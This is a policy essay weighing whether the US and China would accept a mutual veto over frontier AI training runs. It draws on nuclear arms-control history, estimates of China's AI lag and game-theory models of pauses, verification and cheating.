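China has been behind in an arms race before. Since at least 2019, American presidents have asked it to join talks with Russia on limiting nuclear weapons, and it has declined. In August 2025, Guo, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said it was "neither reasonable nor realistic" to ask China to join. He argued that China's nuclear strength was nowhere near the American level, that its policy and security environment were different, and that the country with the largest arsenal should make deep cuts first. One difference in policy is that China, unlike the United States, promises never to use nuclear weapons first.

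China's nuclear arsenal is indeed much smaller than America's. Dawn reported at the time that the United States and Russia held almost 90 percent of the world's nuclear weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2025 the American military had about 3,700 stockpiled warheads and the Chinese military about 600. China was still making the same argument in October 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Of nuclear arms and men* (2026), even though its arsenal had been growing quickly.

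Identical terms would have affected the two countries very differently. A freeze would have preserved an American advantage of about six to one. An equal ceiling at the American level would not have limited China at all, but the accompanying inspections could have exposed a small force that relies partly on concealment. Chinese officials seldom put it this way and prefer to talk about responsibility, but their offers show the concern more clearly. In 2020 Fu Cong, then China's chief arms-control official, said that China would gladly join the talks if the United States came down to the Chinese level, but that he did not expect this to happen.

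China seems to have reduced its demands since then. Trump said on 19 November 2026 that when he asked the Chinese to stop building nuclear weapons, they asked whether he would cut 2,000 of his own. He called that "a hard thing". The United States would still have nearly three times as many warheads as China after such a cut, based on 2025 figures. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports his account and notes that Xi's remarks that day left out the usual demand for deep American cuts before any negotiation. The two presidents and Putin agreed to a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

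In this history, China refused limits that would have kept it behind and asked the leader to cut back first. This does not show that a follower will refuse any equal limit, though it is often read that way. A mutual pause on AI training or a low FLOP threshold would also keep China behind, but a veto that applied only at the frontier would come close to meeting its condition, because it would let China catch up first.

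American and Chinese officials met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China then declined to continue the talks because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. A government that links arms control to other disputes will assume that Washington might do the same and veto a Chinese training run because of a quarrel over Taiwan or trade.

### Limits and inspections China has accepted

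China has nevertheless let foreign inspectors into sensitive places. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when it took effect in 1997, and international inspectors have since visited its chemical industry hundreds of times. The treaty also lets any other member demand a short-notice inspection of almost any site, although no member has ever done so. China has a separate agreement that lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect civilian nuclear plants, but only those Beijing selects. In both cases the inspectors work for an international body in which China has a seat, and they report what they find but do not decide what China may build.

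The World Trade Organization is a closer parallel, because its rulings can overturn domestic policy. To join in 2001, China accepted harsher terms than most other members, including special reviews of its trade policy for a decade. After losing a case over its export limits on rare earths in 2014, it removed the quotas. Yet when an international tribunal ruled against its claims in the South China Sea in 2016, Beijing called the decision null and void. Chinese leaders have tolerated foreign judgments in commercial disputes when they stood to gain a lot. They would probably regard frontier AI as a matter of security and reject an American veto, as they rejected the South China Sea ruling, unless the benefits were very great.

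Some influential Chinese scientists think AI is dangerous enough to justify firm limits. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan and other Chinese experts joined Western colleagues in calling for "red lines". These would bar AI systems from copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval, and from helping to design weapons of mass destruction. The scientists also asked each government to register its own developers' training runs above a certain size. Xue advises the Chinese government on AI, so such ideas do reach officials. But the scientists did not suggest giving any country a veto over another's training.

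The AI Futures Project reaches the most optimistic conclusion about Beijing. According to *Introducing Plan A*, its forecasters allowed themselves to imagine a wise American government but required every other country to behave as it naturally would, including by trying to thwart the United States. They still found it plausible that China would agree to joint regulation. They expect China to prefer an enforced tie to losing, and they think its leaders share American worries that AI is moving too fast, disrupting society and possibly threatening human survival.

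The argument that China would accept a veto because it is losing is strong if Chinese leaders believe that they are losing and that defeat would be terrible. *The Cairo Review* doubts that they hold the second belief. It says officials in Beijing surely know the American theory that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence will gain a decisive advantage, but have probably not thought through its implications. If they expect AI to spread more like electricity than like a superweapon, they can tolerate second place, and an American veto looks like a large concession. In the project's scenario, both countries also agree on a shared ceiling and inspect each other's data centres, so it is better evidence that China might accept a cap than that it would submit each large training run to Washington for approval.

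### Which forms of veto Beijing could sign

The operating-licence veto is the least likely to succeed. An American power to shut down Chinese computers wholesale is incompatible with any reading of digital sovereignty. China summoned Nvidia over a rumoured kill switch, so it is unlikely to be sufficiently reassured by holding the same power over American chips.

A veto over frontier training runs conflicts with the doctrine's language about choosing one's own path, though China could present it as a limit it had freely accepted. Beijing would have good reason to consider the veto if the trigger were a capability that no country had reached. It would probably also want the chip controls lifted, Chinese-made locks on Chinese chips, and a definite list of grounds for refusal, such as a failed test for loss of control. Such a list would fit the Chinese texts on safety much better than a power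 to refuse without giving a reason. But it would also reduce Beijing's leverage over Washington, so China would have to decide whether it cared more about blocking American runs or protecting its own.

The rule-change veto fits Chinese doctrine best, provided that the starting rules permit training. Much like China's veto in the Security Council, it would let Beijing block any new limit on Chinese AI. If the starting rules forbade large runs, China would object for the same reasons it would object to a frontier-run veto, and sooner, because the ban would apply to Chinese laboratories while they were still catching up.

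## Would a smaller lead make the United States more willing?

In Aarne and Petrie's model, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning the race refuses an equal agreement, while a leader with a 70 percent chance joins. So if China is catching up, American officials should find a symmetric veto easier to accept over time. But a smaller lead would also give the United States less time to react if China cheated, and Washington might prefer to try to pull ahead again.

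### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It measures the American lead as the time since the best American score was last no higher than the best Chinese score to date, treating scores within one point as equal. This raw lead averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025 and ranged from four to 14. In December 2025, for example, the best Chinese models scored about 145. The best American score had passed that level in April, when OpenAI released o3, so the lead was about eight months.

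Most of the newer figures compare open models with closed ones. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the best American models are closed, so this gap is similar to the one between China and the United States. Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on its index, in the first months of 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted how many days an open model took to match a closed model's score. On 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier, while Amazon's Ergo, an open American model, was 177.

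Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reaches a similar figure by comparing the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by the time a person would need. Closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could. The maximum task length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. At the closed models' rate, open models were 5.5 × log₂(1.74), or about 4.4 months, behind. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but Mozilla adds that the gap resets with every release cycle.

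The lead is larger in some of the areas that matter most to governments. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open model at cyber tasks, the Chinese GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), had found a gap of four to seven months with slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

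Public tests may also understate how far the follower is behind. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Part of that difference may come from the testing itself. To keep their questions private, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose bugs can lower the scores.

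News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence, which measured a 6 percent shortfall in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. By October it was around 3 percent, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-run China Daily. These percentages compare test scores, not dates, and scores bunch together when a test gets too easy for the best models, so a 3 percent shortfall could represent a few weeks of work or most of a year.

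The gap may not keep shrinking. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported in late November that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind because of export controls, Chinese chip systems that are still maturing, and a crackdown on distillation.

### Chips, copying and hidden models

The gap in training compute is much wider than the gap in scores. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-5 and that the Chinese company Moonshot used 4.2 × 10²⁴ to train Kimi K2 Thinking, about a sixteenth as much. GPT-5 scored 150 and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145. Epoch labels the GPT-5 estimate "speculative", but even a large error would leave a wide gap in compute. According to the newsletter Interconnects, Moonshot's later Kimi K3 competed with the best American models using "far, far fewer resources".

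Chinese laboratories may be more efficient, as Bloomberg Intelligence suggests. They can also learn from whoever is ahead by reading published research, hiring people who know the methods, or training their own models on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. A laboratory that depends on distillation needs a better model to copy, so it will find passing a rival harder than following one.

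American laboratories also have unpublished models that outsiders cannot test. According to Tech Jack Solutions, Epoch infers that closed laboratories' unpublished models may make the true lag longer than four months. These models are harder to distil because outsiders cannot collect their outputs. They would also complicate a veto: if the treaty defined the frontier by capability, Washington would have to tell Beijing how good its hidden models were.

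### Why six months can become twelve

If Beijing vetoed an American training run, the American lead would last for the catch-up time, the time the follower needs to draw level once the leader stops. Gan shows why this can be longer than the raw lead. In his model, the follower's own research closes a fixed amount, *a*, of the gap each month. Diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader, closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap.

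If the leader halts when the gap is *G*₀, the gap then shrinks by *a* + δ*G* a month. After *t* months it is

*G*(*t*) = (*G*₀ + *a*/δ)e^(−δ*t*) − *a*/δ.

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time,

*T* = ln(1 + *u*)/δ, where *u* = δ*G*₀/*a*.

The quantity *u* compares what the follower gets from diffusion with what it gets from its own research at the moment the leader stops.

The raw lead is the time the follower would take to close the gap if it kept moving at its initial speed, or *G*₀/(*a* + δ*G*₀). Suppose *u* is 3.9 and the follower closes 13.2 percent of the remaining gap each month through diffusion. The raw lead is then six months, but the catch-up time is twelve. The follower closes the first half of the gap in under four months, while there is still a lot to copy, but takes more than eight to close the second half because it increasingly has to work things out for itself. A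 leader with half the gap would therefore still have about eight months, if nothing else changed.

The twelve-month catch-up time is an assumption. Gan took it and the six-month lead from the AI Futures Project, then worked backwards to find how much diffusion they implied. In his full model, in which research speeds up as AI improves, the follower gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader. If the real share is lower, the United States has less time than the example suggests. A follower that learned nothing from the leader and kept moving at the same speed would catch up in six months, the length of the lead.

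### How long a mutual pause could last

Gan uses catch-up time to find out when two rivals could keep to a mutual pause. During the proposed 36-month pause, safety research continues and each country's stock of chips keeps growing, with total computing power doubling every six months. If the follower secretly restarted training on the first day, it would need twelve months to reach the level at which the leader had stopped. If it waited a year, it would have more chips and would need only 8.6 months, and after two years it would need 5.7.

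The leader therefore has less and less time to discover the cheating and restart its own programme. More intensive monitoring can make up for this, but both countries have to pay for it. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats without the other responding in time. He chose these payoffs and the cost of monitoring as illustrations rather than estimating them from evidence.

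Compared with an open race, a country gains 2.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.5 if it complies. Compliance is therefore at least as good as cheating only if monitoring keeps a cheat's chance of success to 68 percent (1.5/2.2) or less. Each country is willing to spend at most its gain of 1.5 on monitoring. At Gan's baseline cost, this pays for enough detection only if a secret programme needs at least 6.9 months to succeed. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9, after which the two countries can no longer support the pause. If monitoring cost half as much, they could support it until month 31.8.

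A pause can satisfy this condition and still look reckless to a government, because monitoring just strong enough to deter cheating has only a 32 percent chance of catching it in time. If Washington insisted on 90 percent, monitoring would cost each country about 5.2 even at the start, more than three times what that country gains from the pause.

On the other hand, Gan counts a breakout as successful as soon as the follower passes the frozen frontier, even though in his main example the leader still reaches the final level of capability first after the scheduled restart. If being briefly ahead is of little use to China, the United States has more time than Gan's model implies.

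### When the rivals are nearly equal

If China is six months behind, it matters a great deal whether it has a sixteenth of America's computing power or an equal amount. The table gives Gan's results at the baseline monitoring cost. In the last three rows the two countries start level, so a country that cheats has no one to catch up with. For those rows, Gan instead asks how many months of full-speed progress the cheating country would need to gain a decisive lead.

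| Position at the start of the pause | Time a secret programme needs | Last month the pause is supportable |
|---|---|---|
| Follower six months behind, 81% of its progress from diffusion | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| Follower six months behind, 61% from diffusion | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| Follower six months behind, 41% from diffusion | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| Follower six months behind, equal compute, no diffusion | 4.4 months | Never |
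| Countries level, twelve months' progress is decisive | 12.0 months | 12.4 |
| Countries level, nine months' progress is decisive | 9.0 months | 5.7 |
| Countries level, six months' progress is decisive | 6.0 months | Never |

The raw lead is the same in the first four rows, but the pause shrinks from a year and a half until it becomes impossible. A follower with its own chips doesn't slow down as it approaches the frontier, and its advantage in a secret programme grows as it adds chips. Halving the cost of monitoring would make a pause possible even with equal compute, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

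A lead in capability can substitute for a lead in chips. Without diffusion, a pause can begin only if the follower is at least 11.6 months behind when it has as much compute as the leader, 7.3 months behind when it has half as much, and 4.9 months behind when it has a quarter. Epoch's long-run average gap of seven months would be slightly too short if the follower had half the leader's compute, and Raschka's three months would be too short in all three cases.

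Beijing would probably ask Washington to lift its chip controls as part of a deal. In this model, the deal would then not last as long, because lifting the controls would move China towards the rows in which it relies on its own computing power. Gan finds that halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months to its catch-up time, while halving diffusion adds 2.9 months. So Washington might do better to trade away some chip controls and protect its laboratories' methods more carefully, although Gan leaves out what either policy would cost.

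Under a symmetric veto over frontier runs, China could keep training until it caught up with the United States, so even if it started well behind, the two countries would eventually be in the bottom half of the table. The locks on their chips would then have to be good enough to stop either country from cheating when neither has a lead.

### Freezing a lead and giving it away

In Gan's model, the leading country gains more from a pause than its rivals do. The pause preserves each country's share of control over the future, and a country with a larger share has more to lose in a catastrophe, so it benefits more from a deal that makes one less likely. The earlier argument about asymmetry therefore doesn't extend to every agreement with equal terms.

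In the baseline, each country would have half of the control after a race. Suppose instead that the leader would have 60 percent and the follower 40. Gan puts the value of surviving at 1 and the value of complete control at 4, with a 40 percent risk of catastrophe if both race and 10 percent if both pause. Pausing also saves each country 0.6 in development costs. Before monitoring costs, the leader gains

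0.3 × (1 + 0.6 × 4) + 0.6 = 1.62,

and the follower gains 0.3 × (1 + 0.4 × 4) + 0.6 = 1.38. The terms are identical, but the stronger country gets more out of them.

A deal that erodes the lead reverses this. If both countries stopped racing but the follower caught up, leaving each with half of the control, the leader would gain 1.26 and the follower 1.74 under the same payoffs. Both deals treat the two countries equally on paper, but Washington cares more about whether a deal freezes its lead or gives it away than about whether the terms are equal.

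The leader still gains from the second deal because racing carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe. With these payoffs, it would prefer to race only if the agreement left it less than 15 percent of the control. Even a leader that cared about relative gains would accept a tie unless it weighted the gap between the two countries' gains more than about 2.6 times as heavily as its own gain. An administration that thinks the race is fairly safe would decide differently.

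A pause that freezes the lead is also harder to maintain, because the follower gains less by complying and is more tempted to cheat. China would therefore have the most reason to break the deal that Washington would like best. When the leader expects 55 percent of the control, the last month in which the two countries can support the pause falls from 18.9 to 10.8, and at 60 percent it falls to 2.9. Roussel and colleagues likewise found the follower harder to restrain during a pause.

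### Less to lose and less time to respond

A shrinking lead makes a symmetric veto more attractive to the United States but also riskier. The United States gives up less by agreeing, because it would soon have lost much of its advantage anyway. A veto over Chinese training also becomes more valuable as China gets closer to training models that would require American consent. But the United States has less time to respond to a secret training run, so it needs better monitoring.

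Which effect is stronger depends on why the lead is shrinking. If Chinese laboratories are mostly copying American methods, they will slow down as they get close, and a lead of a few months still gives the United States a useful amount of time. If they are catching up with their own chips and ideas, the same lead gives it much less. The large gap in training compute suggests that China is still closer to the first case, so a mutual pause would be easier to police now than after Huawei can supply China's laboratories with chips. Pausing now would also mean stopping while the United States still feels it is winning.

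Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, also expects governments' incentives to depend sensitively on the size of the lead. He assumes that the United States is seven months ahead and mainly wants to reduce risk. With a larger lead, it could give more weight to whether AI had really become safe enough to lift the limits, even if that was hard to verify, but with a smaller lead it would need a clearer test.

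So far, Washington has responded to a narrower gap mainly by trying to widen it, and the November rule on chips in overseas data centres fits that pattern. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, described American AI policy in July as at a "crucial crossroads". Over the next two months, American officials debated a ban on open models and decided against it, according to Mozilla.

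This response makes sense if officials think they can restore the lead. Ahmed's report that Chinese models may fall nine months behind would encourage them. A smaller lead would do more to change their minds if they believed that controls had stopped working and that China would catch up whatever they did.

### Why a declining leader might want a deal early

A leader that expects to be overtaken has a reason to negotiate while it is still strong. It could ask for terms that reflect its advantage, such as a pause that freezes the gap. But the follower may accept those terms today and reject them later, once it is strong enough to demand better ones. Political scientists call this a commitment problem because the follower cannot credibly promise to keep the deal, even if both countries would prefer it to a conflict.

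James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) used this problem to explain preventive war. A declining state may attack a rising one, even when neither has misjudged the other, because the declining state expects worse terms later. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that bargaining breaks down when power shifts quickly and the shift is large compared with what the two sides save by not fighting.

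An invented example shows why the size of the shift matters. Suppose two states have 100 units of benefit to divide this year and another 100 next year. The leader could impose a division now that gives it 80 percent of both years' benefits, but it would lose 20 units in doing so, leaving it with 140. If it makes a deal instead, the follower can offer it at most all 100 units this year, and next year the leader will get only what its remaining strength can secure. If that is 50, the deal can be worth as much as 150, and the leader can accept. If it is 30, the best possible deal is worth 130, less than the leader could get by imposing a division. The follower would be willing to promise more for next year, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once next year came.

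The leading AI power could try to stop a rival from overtaking it without going to war, by racing for a decisive advantage, cutting the rival off from chips, or sabotaging the rival's data centres. Washington could therefore become less cooperative if it believed China was about to surge ahead, whereas a slow decline in the US lead would leave more room for a bargain.

Gan points out that the dangerous shift may also be hard to see. In Powell's theory the balance of power itself moves, but during Gan's pause the gap between the two countries' models stays the same. The follower's ability to close that gap grows with every new chip, and an American official who looked only at benchmark scores would miss this.

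China has the opposite incentive. If it expects to be stronger in three years, it can stall or sign an agreement that is easy to leave. Its record in nuclear talks suggests that it would resist a deal that froze the gap and prefer a veto that let it catch up first, which is the version Washington likes least.

Exit clauses would matter a great deal to a declining leader, because a rising state could use them to leave once it had caught up. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal from an agreement to limit AI. He chose that period for a different danger, that a state outside the agreement might obtain enough chips to catch up with the leading signatories. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so the signatories would have time to respond. The same notice would give Washington some protection against a Chinese withdrawal, but only if China hadn't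 already built what it needed.

Locks on chips could make the promise more believable. Once China's data centres run on locked chips, it could not start a frontier run without an American signature, even if it had become stronger, unless it broke the locks or replaced the chips. Either would take time and might be visible. This argument for a symmetric veto should appeal to a leader in decline, because the American key would be most useful after the American lead had gone. The key would be much less useful if China could make plenty of unlocked chips.

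The United States would have to decide whether to accept a veto long before China overtook it. China is between three and ten months behind, depending on the measure, while the estimate Ansari cites for on-chip metering implies that it would take at least five and a half years to get enough of the new chips into use. If the United States waited for a Chinese laboratory to catch up before starting work on the locks, China could spend those years training models more capable than the best American ones.

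## Have leading powers accepted equal limits on weapons before?

Leading powers have accepted equal limits on weapons, mostly when they expected to lose their lead anyway or when the limit did not cover the weapons in which they were strongest. The closest parallel to the present American position comes from around 1970, when the United States was about five years ahead of the Soviet Union in missiles that carried several warheads. It chose to keep those missiles rather than pursue a limit on them.

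### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch offered the United Nations a plan to give them up. An international authority would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic work, starting with the uranium mines, and would send out inspectors. Any country that broke the rules would be punished, and no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the controls were working.

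The final rules would have been the same for everyone, but the order of the steps favoured the United States. The Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up control of its uranium while the Americans still had their bombs. If the plan had then collapsed, the Americans would also have known how to make more. The Soviet government had few allies in the UN and expected to be outvoted in the new authority too.

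Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months, and the veto would stay. Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. In December the UN's atomic commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

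The Baruch Plan is weak evidence that a leader will offer to give up a decisive weapon, though people sometimes cite it as proof. Under the plan, the United States would have given up little until the Soviet Union had given up its chance of catching up. A symmetric veto would restrain the leader from the first day and give the follower the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

### The Washington Naval Treaty, 1922

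Britain, which had the world's largest navy, accepted equal naval limits with the United States in 1922. The Washington Naval Treaty allowed each country 525,000 tons of battleships and other capital ships. Japan got 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Britain was deep in debt after the First World War, and the Americans were building a fleet that would have overtaken its own, so Britain agreed to equal limits to avoid a race it expected to lose.

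Japan accepted an unequal limit for a similar reason. A race against American industry would probably have left it further behind. Its navy had wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage, which it thought was enough to defend against a fleet that had crossed the Pacific. It settled for 60 percent after the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. But Japan resented the ratio, demanded equality in the 1930s, and left the treaty system when the others refused.

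The treaty reduced spending on battleships for more than a decade. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains that it could do this without inspectors because shipyards spent several years building each battleship in the open, where spies and journalists could count them. Meanwhile, the navies competed by building cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit.

### The Limited Test Ban, 1963

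The Limited Test Ban Treaty banned American, Soviet and British nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water on identical terms, but allowed them underground. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara told the Senate that the treaty would slow Soviet progress and prolong American superiority because the United States had much more experience of underground testing.

Opponents such as the physicist Edward Teller disputed this. They argued that the treaty would stop the United States from matching what Soviet scientists had learned about very large weapons and missile defence from recent tests, which included the largest nuclear explosions in history. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, supported the treaty on condition that the government kept up a vigorous underground testing programme and stayed ready to resume tests in the atmosphere. The Senate approved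 the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

Supporters also wanted to end radioactive fallout, but both camps wanted to protect the American lead. A total test ban would have been a harder test of whether the leading power would accept an equal limit. Negotiators had failed to agree on one because the United States wanted about seven on-site inspections a year, to tell underground tests from earthquakes, while the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three. He regarded more as a cover for spying.

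### SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 1972

The Soviet Union rejected equal limits on weapons while it was behind the United States. According to Kieninger's *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (2016), it turned down President Johnson's 1964 proposal to freeze strategic weapons, which would have made American superiority permanent. When Johnson raised the subject with the Soviet premier Aleksey Kosygin in 1967, Kosygin stonewalled or changed the subject. Kieninger attributes this to Soviet leaders' desire to reach parity before negotiating. China has likewise refused to join nuclear talks with Washington and Moscow while behind.

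By 1972 the Soviet buildup had produced rough parity with the United States, and the two countries signed two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each to defending its capital and one missile field against incoming missiles. The other agreement, called SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Its limits were unequal. The Soviet Union could have 1,607 on land and 740 on submarines, while the United States could have 1,054 and 656.

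The Nixon administration accepted fewer launchers than the Soviet Union because American missiles carried more warheads. Alexander Haig, a White House official, wrote to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that American missiles carried about 5,900 warheads and Soviet missiles 3,700. Another official, Marshall Wright, warned that the public would notice only that the United States had fewer launchers. Congress soon asked that any future treaty give the United States limits no lower than the Soviet Union's.

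### The multiple-warhead decision

The American advantage in warheads came from the MIRV, or multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle, which lets one missile send several warheads to different targets. MIRVs make striking first more tempting. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker could fire all its missiles and destroy only about half of the other side's. With ten per missile, it could target all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800 in reserve.

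The United States first tested MIRVs in August 1968. The following spring Gerard Smith, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, proposed a policy called "Stop Where We Are", under which the United States and the Soviet Union would freeze their missile numbers and give up MIRVs and missile defences. He warned that if a treaty left some weapons unrestricted, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Nixon did not let him put the plan to the Soviets.

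According to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, Nixon asked in June 1969 who would benefit from a moratorium on MIRVs. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, did not think the United States would. Smith said that in ten years MIRVs would leave both countries worse off, because of the difference in how much their missiles could carry. Nixon called Smith's plan "a gimmick". Wheeler was thinking about the current balance, while Smith was thinking about what would happen after the Soviets caught up.

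Some of the officials in the room weren't sure the United States was ahead. The Soviet Union had tested a missile with three warheads, and Defence Secretary Melvin Laird said that if all those tests had succeeded, the Soviets might have moved ahead. In fact, they had not moved ahead. Krepon writes in *Why MIRV?* that the missile tested was a forerunner of MIRVs, not a true MIRV, but that supporters of the American programme used the tests to argue it was already too late for a ban.

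A ban had to come before either country finished its flight tests, and the United States finished in the summer of 1970. Satellites and radar could detect the tests, but once a missile was in its silo, nobody outside could tell how many warheads it carried. A declassified American paper held by the National Security Archive concluded that only highly intrusive inspections might verify a ban on deployment alone. Limits on AI training have a similar deadline, because inspectors can watch a large data centre during a training run, but afterwards the developer can copy the finished model onto a few drives.

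In the spring of 1970, the US Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging the United States and the Soviet Union to suspend deployment of new strategic weapons. The White House responded by offering Moscow a ban on MIRVs (multiple warheads on one missile that can each hit a different target) that, according to Kieninger, it had designed for Moscow to refuse. The American proposal would have banned testing and deployment, allowed production, and required on-site inspections. The Soviet counterproposal would have banned production and deployment but allowed testing, with no inspections.

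Both versions applied the same rules to both countries, but each favoured the country that proposed it. The Americans had nearly finished testing, so their version would have let them build and store MIRVs while preventing the Soviets from developing any. The Soviet version would have let the Soviets keep testing until they caught up. A veto that applied only to frontier training runs would resemble the Soviet version, because the country that was behind could keep training models until it reached the frontier.

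An outside committee that advised Nixon, chaired by the banker John McCloy, suggested combining the two proposals by adding a ban on flight tests to the Soviet one. According to a memo in the National Security Archive, the committee complained that the United States had never offered a test ban without on-site inspections. American briefing notes from May 1972, *Special SALT BriefNotes*, blamed the Soviet counterproposals for the failure. But the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalled Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, joking that the Soviets were smart to propose banning something that only the Americans had. Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) quotes Dobrynin's account.

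### The Soviet catch-up and Kissinger's regrets

In June 1972 Kissinger told senators he was confident that the American lead in warheads would last through the five-year agreement even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs. The Soviets began testing MIRVs in 1973 and deploying them in 1974, then added about 500 warheads a year to their land-based missiles. Those missiles were also bigger than the American ones. In the Army Corps of Engineers' oral history *Edward L. Rowny*, Rowny, an American general and negotiator, said the Minuteman III carried three warheads and the largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, carried ten.

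The United States was still ahead in submarine missiles, and the Soviet threat to its silos may have been smaller than it looked. The researcher Pavel Podvig argued in 2008 that this "window of vulnerability" had never existed. But American officials at the time believed the threat was real and began to ask for the limits they had earlier avoided.

In May 1973 Kissinger asked the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev to stop testing MIRVs for land-based missiles, which would have left only the United States with them. Brezhnev refused. That summer Kissinger privately admitted that the American position was "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". In March 1974 he offered to let the Soviets have more missiles overall if the Americans could have more with MIRVs, but Brezhnev insisted on equal numbers. In November they agreed on 1,320 MIRV launchers each. This still allowed the Soviets more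 warheads on land, because their missiles could carry more. Kissinger (1974) had warned in a memo for an October meeting, *NSC Meeting, 10/18/1974*, that equal numbers could leave "a massive technological arms race" in features such as MIRVs.

Kissinger told reporters that December, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". Five years later he told the Senate that both countries would have been better off without MIRVs. In a 1983 essay in Time, *A New Approach to Arms Control*, he wrote that MIRVs had "doomed the SALT approach" and gave three reasons for having gone ahead with them. MIRVs were the only new offensive programme with funding while Soviet missile numbers were growing quickly. The administration doubted that Soviet missiles would become accurate enough to threaten American ones in the foreseeable future. And the Soviets had ignored American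 hints about a ban.

Michael Krepon, who wrote the *Arms Control Wonk* post, calls these accounts "a bit disingenuous" because Kissinger had described the coming danger in a July 1970 memo to Nixon. But the decision also had serious defenders. Krepon's later *Arms Control Wonk* post, *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), quotes Laird's argument that MIRVs were the only feasible answer to the Soviet buildup when Congress was hostile to defence spending. It also quotes William Hyland, a close Kissinger colleague, who thought the decision had damaged American security but doubted that Nixon could have got a ban past both the Pentagon and Moscow.

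Nobody knows whether the Soviets would have agreed to stop in 1969, because the Americans never made them a serious offer. But the American government based its decision on an advantage that lasted about five years, and when it later wanted a limit, it couldn't get the Soviets to accept one. American officials who assume they can negotiate over AI later, from as strong a position as they have now, are taking a similar risk.

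### Why inspection can make a country less safe

Coe and Vaynman offer a different explanation for why arms control is rare. The openness that proves a country is complying with an agreement can also help its rival attack it. Without this problem, two rivals should usually be able to agree on limits that leave both better off, provided that arming is expensive and inspectors can catch cheats.

In their model, one state might arm in secret while the other watches. If future payoffs count as much as present ones, the first state keeps to a deal when

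[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*D* − *k*.

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in one round, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the amount the deal saves the two states together, which the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. *D* is how much better off the cheating state would be if it armed successfully than if it were punished, and *k* is the cost of arming.

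Suppose *S* is 10, *D* is 40, *k* is 1 and λ is 0.2. The watching state then needs at least a 62.5 percent chance of detecting an attempt. If arming gets a little easier and λ rises to 0.25, it needs about 87 percent. It may have to send inspectors to reach that level, and they would also see where the other country's defences are weak. If they learn too much, the watching state would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection is enough to catch cheating and still safe for the inspected country.

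Between the world wars, the great powers could limit battleships without inspectors but would have needed inspectors to limit armies and air forces. Britain opposed inspections partly because it didn't want anyone to find out how low its stocks of war material were. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed inspectors even though it had stopped its weapons programmes by 1996. Saddam Hussein feared that the Americans would use what the inspectors saw to overthrow him, and American officials took his secrecy as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

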